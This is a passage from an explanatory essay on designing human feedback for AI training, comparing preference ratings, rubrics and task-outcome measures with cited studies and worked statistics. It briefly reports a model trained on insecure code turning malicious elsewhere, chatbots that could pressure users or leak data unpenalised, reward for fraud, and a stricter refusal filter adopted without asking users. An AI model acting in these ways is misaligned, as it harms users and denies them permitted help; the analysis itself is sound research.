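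Comparing the rates of rare failures requires very large samples. Suppose one reply leads to a flood for 1 in 1,000 tenants, and another, which leaves out a valve step, does so for 2 in 1,000. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 23,500 tenants per reply for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 0.05 level. A heating engineer who read the second reply could spot the missing step in a minute.

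### Skill, luck and missing people

If one tenant fixes her boiler in four minutes and another takes forty, the difference may have little to do with the AI replies they used, because the first tenant may know more about boilers. A reward model trained on such outcomes would score the first tenant's reply higher even if her skill explained the faster repair. Having each tenant try both replies doesn't solve this, because by the second attempt she already knows what to do.

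Random assignment makes groups similar on average, but small groups can still differ by chance. In METR's first trial, the tasks that allowed AI took 34% longer in the raw data, but they also happened to be slightly harder. The estimate fell to 19% once the researchers adjusted for difficulty using the developers' own forecasts, so correcting even this measured outcome depended on human judgement.

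Variation between people also helps explain the weak results in RealHumanEval. Completion times had a standard deviation of 153 seconds. If that was the spread between participants, detecting a 64-second difference with 80% probability would take about 90 people per group. The study had 39 people working alone and roughly 25 to 35 using each model in each form.

AI outputs can also help on some tasks and hurt on others, which an average can hide. Participants with AI help spent 26.3% less time than those without it on tasks that involved rearranging data, but 11.4% more on algorithmic puzzles. Feedback based on outcomes from one kind of task could therefore reward the wrong behaviour on another.

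Missing outcomes can bias the results too. In METR's second trial, some developers were less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. The maker of a chatbot would face a similar problem if tenants who failed to fix their boilers closed the app without reporting back.

### Harms outside the task

A measure of task success covers only what its designers include. Mozannar and colleagues point out that their measures would miss insecure code, which can still pass every hidden test, or any loss of programmers' own skills from relying on AI. In the shopping study, utility depended on one requirement and the price, so a chatbot could have pressured shoppers or revealed private information without lowering its score.

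People can also finish faster without doing more valuable work. METR's survey gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that might have taken days without it. The time saved is large, but the dashboard may hardly matter to the project. Some developers in METR's second trial also said that their code quality differed depending on whether they used AI, which a comparison of hours would not measure.

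The task itself can be harmful. If a user asks for an email that tricks people into revealing their passwords, the email scores higher on the user's measure of success the more people it tricks. A developer who trained a model on that outcome without separately judging harm would reward the model for helping with fraud.

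## When should each kind of feedback be used?

The choice depends mostly on what the developer knows before she collects labels. If she knows who will read the replies, she can state a purpose. If she knows which failures matter, she can state criteria, and if she can watch people use the replies, she can measure outcomes. She can collect general ratings without any of this, and they are sometimes the better choice even when she has it.

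| Kind of feedback | What it needs | What it costs | What it misses | Work it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General preference rating | Annotators whose tastes resemble the users' | One quick judgement per pair | The reason for the choice and the reader the annotator imagined | Creative writing, conversation, finding unexpected failures |
| Stated purpose | Evidence about who the users are and what they want | Research on users, plus new labels for any group left out | Users who don't fit the description | Questions whose best answer depends on the reader, such as medical advice |
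| Stated criterion | A rule that annotators can apply in the same way | Time to write the rules, and one judgement per rule | Anything no rule mentions | Safety rules, required formats, known failures |
| Task outcome | People doing the task, and a measure of success | Minutes to hours per result | Late, rare or unmeasured effects | Code and other work with quick results, and claims users can't check on sight |

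### The case for general ratings

General ratings work best where quality is a matter of taste. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) sorts labelling tasks by how much they depend on the annotator's background. Counting the words in a document has one right answer. Labelling the contents of a photograph leaves some ambiguity, but guidelines can settle most cases. Whether a remark is sexist depends on the annotator's experiences and beliefs, so reasonable people will disagree. For such questions, Kraus and Kroll advise researchers to rely on concepts that most people understand but can't define precisely. A definition detailed enough to settle every case would no longer match what people mean by the word.

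This approach makes the choice of annotators more important. The developer has to recruit people who resemble her users, and she needs more of them when she expects more disagreement.

General ratings also help when the developer doesn't know how a model will fail. Similarly, Sparrow's testers found harms outside its specific rules when they looked for harm in general. Once the developer has identified a fault, from patterns in the ratings or from the reasons annotators give, she can write a criterion for it.

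The third case is a model that serves many purposes. To use task-tied feedback, the developer of a general assistant would need a purpose or a rubric for every kind of request, and would still miss some. General ratings avoid that work, but they are a good substitute only if a model trained on them also does well at specific tasks.

### Does feedback on one task carry over to others?

*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on different sets of 5,000 prompts. The prompts were competition mathematics, questions from the web (mostly about science and engineering) or open-ended conversation. One reward depended on whether the model's final answer matched a known solution. The other was a score from a reward model that was trained on human preferences and wasn't given the solution. Checking an answer ties the reward to a task in a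 similar way to measuring a task outcome, although the two are not the same.

| Training prompts | Reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | Correct answer | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Web questions | Correct answer | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
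| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
| Conversation | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Training on conversation with a general score improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. Training on mathematics by checking answers raised the conversation score from 4.3 to 29.9, a large gain but less than half of what training on conversation achieved.

The kind of reward explains only part of this difference. With mathematics prompts, switching from rewarding correct answers to using the reward model's scores improved conversation performance by only 4.4 points. Keeping the reward model but switching from mathematics to conversation prompts added another 26.9 points. The reward model's general scores helped most when the training prompts were also general.

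The results favour general ratings as a starting point for a general assistant, with two reservations. The AI judge that scored the conversations may favour the same kinds of responses as the reward model, and with a second AI judge, the gap between the conversation-trained model and the one trained on mathematical answers shrank from 31 points to 13. Much of the improvement also probably came from abilities the model already had, since its programming score rose by 24 points after training on mathematics prompts that contained almost no programming.

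Feedback on explicit requirements can carry over to new settings too. *VerIF* (2025) reports that a model trained with checks on whether it followed single English instructions also improved at following instructions in other languages and in longer conversations. *Autorubric* provides weaker evidence. After its short training run, scores on a separate test held steady or rose for eight of nine types of instruction, but the overall gain could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28).

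The ability to mark answers against criteria also partly transfers between subjects. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small judge model trained on science rubrics scored 0.718 on medical ones, where 1 is perfect. A judge trained on medical rubrics did better.

### Feedback that carries over too far

A model can also apply feedback too broadly. If a developer rewards short boiler instructions for tenants, the model may learn to give everyone short answers.

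In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) tested ordinary preference training on 100 written requests, such as one to answer specific Python questions with code and no explanation. For each request, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to prefer answers revised to follow the request over the original answers. On prompts where the request applied, the model scored 0.33 for following it, on a scale where 1 means much better than before. On prompts where the request didn't apply, the model's behaviour changed by 0.52, when it should not have changed at all. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the first but not in the second.

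The solution was to include examples where the feedback does not apply. GPT-4 wrote prompts that resembled the relevant ones but called for no change, such as "Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?" The model learned to keep its original answers to these and to unrelated prompts, and to adopt the new behaviour where the feedback applied. The score for following requests rose to 0.56, and the unwanted change fell to 0.15. GPT-4, rather than people, did most of the scoring.

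The problem persists in newer models. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) cites a 2025 finding that a model trained to write insecure code also behaved maliciously in conversations unrelated to code.

Another way to limit the spread is to record the situation in which each person gave feedback. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) had people design rewards for a simulated robot arm that moved around a table, a vase and a person. Participants used sliders to set how much the arm's distance from each one mattered. They either looked for one setting that worked in every room or chose a separate setting for each room, and an algorithm then combined the separate settings.

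The algorithm treats each setting as evidence only about how the robot should move in that room:

P(w_i | w, room i) ∝ exp(β × value of path i under w)

Here w is the unknown set of true weights, w_i is the participant's setting for room i, and path i is the robot's route with that setting. A higher β means assuming a more reliable designer. The algorithm multiplies these probabilities across the rooms, along with a starting probability for w, to find which weights fit all the evidence. If a room contains no vase, the vase slider doesn't affect the path, so its setting there can't mislead the algorithm about vases.

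Separate design took 51% less time on average in a grid-based navigation game with 30 people and the robot study with 60. It also led to 70% less regret (the shortfall from the best possible behaviour) in new environments. The advantage depended on how the task was divided. In the navigation game, separate design did better when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features, but the methods performed about the same with two or all five. The time saving was clear with five environments but not with three, seven or nine.

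The study by Ratner and colleagues shows how a developer could build one general reward from judgements tied to particular tasks, as long as she stores the task with each judgement. It doesn't show that people know what they want in each situation, because the researchers showed participants the path they were supposed to produce.

### Designs that combine both kinds

A developer can use more than one kind of feedback, as DeepMind did when it trained Sparrow on both rule judgements and general preferences. The developer then has to decide how much weight to give each kind.

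Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, combined an automatic measure of success with experts' criteria. Their model rewrites a question so that a search system will find passages containing the answer. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into four criteria for an AI judge and compared the judge's scores with the experts' grades before training. The reward was

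reward = a × search score + (1 − a) × rubric score

Without any rewriting, the top three results contained an answer for 71.9% of questions. Training on the search score alone left this figure unchanged. Adding the rubric raised it to 74.0%, 73.6% and 73.9% when the weight *a* was 0.85, 0.70 and 0.55, so the exact weight hardly mattered within this range. But the researchers didn't test the rubric alone, so it's unclear whether the search score still contributed anything.

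Rubrics can help when success is rare, because they can still rank failed attempts. The training algorithm compares eight attempts at the same question and gets no training signal if all eight receive the same reward. If the model succeeds on 10% of attempts, all eight will fail 0.9⁸ = 43% of the time. In this experiment, however, the search score already gave partial credit, and adding the rubric raised the share of groups with differing rewards only from 41% to about 44%, so the improvement probably came from what the criteria measured.

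Weights can be misleading if the two signals vary by different amounts. Suppose an outcome and a rubric each have a weight of 0.5, but replies to the same prompt typically differ by 0.1 on the outcome and 0.4 on the rubric. The rubric will have four times as much influence on which reply wins. Yin and colleagues faced this problem when they used correct answers for mathematics and a reward model for conversation, so they divided the reward model's scores by 20. The resulting model scored 81.0 in mathematics and 46.5 in conversation, compared with 78.6 and 54.0 when the reward model was used for both. The better choice depends on which ability the developer values more.

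The choice of criteria in a rubric can matter more than their weights. Gunjal and colleagues found that keeping only the essential criteria lowered their HealthBench score from 37.2% to 34.9%, whereas removing the importance labels did not lower it. *Open Rubric System* (2026) describes how to adapt a general rubric to a new field by comparing the rubric's verdicts with a small set of human preferences from that field, then adding, deleting or rewording criteria where the same errors recur.

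Wojtowicz and colleagues combined general choices with reasons from the same people. Participants made 20 choices between films or between responses to a moral dilemma. After each choice, some of them saw what the system had inferred, such as a liking for emotional depth, and could correct it. The system then looked for preferences θ that minimised

loss on the choices + (μ/2) × ‖θ − θ̄‖²

plus a small penalty on large values. Here θ̄ represents the preferences the participant had confirmed or corrected, and μ sets how much they count. Every new choice adds to the first term, while μ stays fixed, so the stated preferences matter most when there are few choices. The learning curves followed this pattern.

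Corrections improved predictions of held-out choices in moral dilemmas by 2.3 or 4.5 percentage points, depending on how participants gave them. For films, one correction format added 2.6 points and the other made no significant difference. The best value of μ, which controls the weight given to stated preferences, was usually between 0.01 and 1 for dilemmas. The live system had used 2, which gave those preferences too much weight. Wojtowicz and colleagues conclude that each new field needs a small pilot to set such values.

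### A pilot with 200 items

A pilot can also help a developer choose how to word the question. Suppose she is deciding between "Which reply is better?" and "Which reply is better for a tenant with no technical knowledge?" She has two people label 200 pairs of replies under the general wording, and two other people label the same pairs under the tenant wording. The annotators agree on 130 pairs (65%) under the general wording and 150 (75%) under the tenant wording.

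The difference is 10 percentage points. If the two sets of results were independent samples, its 95% interval would be

10 ± 100 × 1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35/200 + 0.75 × 0.25/200) = 10 ± 8.9

or roughly 1 to 19 points. In fact, both sets use the same 200 pairs, and a paired analysis can be more precise. For paired data, Kraus and Kroll use McNemar's test, which depends only on the items whose result changed. Suppose the annotators agreed on 30 pairs only under the tenant wording and on 10 only under the general one. The difference is still 10 points, but the interval narrows to about 4 to 16.

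To find out what the extra agreement is worth, she needs an assumption about mistakes. Suppose one reply in each pair is truly better, and every annotator picks it with probability p, independently of the others. As with the stent question, two annotators then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so

p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

Agreement of 65% implies that annotators are right 77% of the time, and agreement of 75% implies 85%.

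Now count each correct choice as +1 and each wrong one as −1. The average is 2p − 1, which is the signal, and the variance is 1 − (2p − 1)², which is the noise. The squared signal-to-noise ratio of one label is therefore

(2p − 1)² / (1 − (2p − 1)²)

The squared signal-to-noise ratio is 0.30/0.70 = 0.43 for the general wording and 0.50/0.50 = 1 for the tenant wording. Averaging n labels multiplies this squared ratio by n, so the general wording needs 1/0.43, or about 2.3 times as many labels, to match the tenant wording. As a check, a majority vote of three people using the general wording would be right 87% of the time, slightly more often than one person using the tenant wording.

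If a label costs more than 2.3 times as much with the tenant wording, the general wording is the cheaper way to get the same signal. But the pilot is consistent with ratios from about 1.1 to 5.4. With average agreement held at 70%, these correspond to true differences in agreement of 1 and 19 percentage points between the wordings. The developer has some evidence that the tenant wording gives more consistent labels, but she needs a larger pilot to know how much extra they are worth.

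### When annotators agree on the wrong answer

The calculation overestimates accuracy if annotators make the same mistakes. Suppose that in 50 of the 200 pairs, the shorter reply leaves out a vital step. Annotators who have read about the tenant always choose the shorter reply because it looks easier to follow, so they agree on all 50 pairs but are wrong every time. The other 100 of their 150 agreements come from the remaining 150 pairs, which implies that they are right 79% of the time on those. Their overall accuracy is then 59% instead of 85%. The general wording would be more accurate, at 77%, if its annotators' mistakes were independent.

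Collecting more labels wouldn't fix this, since a larger majority would choose the same wrong reply. Asking an expert to settle only the disputed pairs wouldn't fix it either, because nobody disagrees about those 50. The expert has to review a random sample that includes pairs on which annotators agree. Even a sample of 50 pairs would be enough to distinguish the two possibilities. The 95% interval would be about 75–95% for an observed accuracy of 85%, and about 45–73% for an observed accuracy of 59%.

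Detailed rules can produce this kind of false confidence. Kraus and Kroll recount how researchers at UCLA sorted television programmes by violence and focused on getting coders to agree. The coders did agree, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a classification few viewers would accept.

Kraus and Kroll's own case study has a different problem, because it didn't ask people about the decision it was meant to inform. The researchers had to choose between two filters that stop a company's AI system from answering controversial questions. The stricter filter blocked 988 questions that the other let through. Eighty people judged whether each question in a sample of 50 called for a subjective or value-based response. Their agreement was low (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.21), but that is acceptable here because the researchers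 wanted to know the spread of opinion. For most of the questions, the answers leaned towards "yes", so the researchers chose the stricter filter. However, they hadn't asked whether the system should refuse to answer, so even perfect agreement wouldn't have shown that users wanted the stricter filter.

The best check depends on which mistake the developer is worried about. A heating engineer reviewing instructions for tenants can spot a missing valve step that the tenants would overlook, but watching a few tenants follow the instructions is a better way to find out whether they understand them. For matters of taste, neither an expert nor a measured outcome can establish which reply is right, so the developer can test whether the labels predict what users choose later.

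Asking people whether the results look right is a weaker test. In the film study by Wojtowicz and colleagues, participants who could confirm or remove the system's inferences clearly preferred the summary of their tastes that used this feedback, but the feedback did not improve predictions of which films they would choose.
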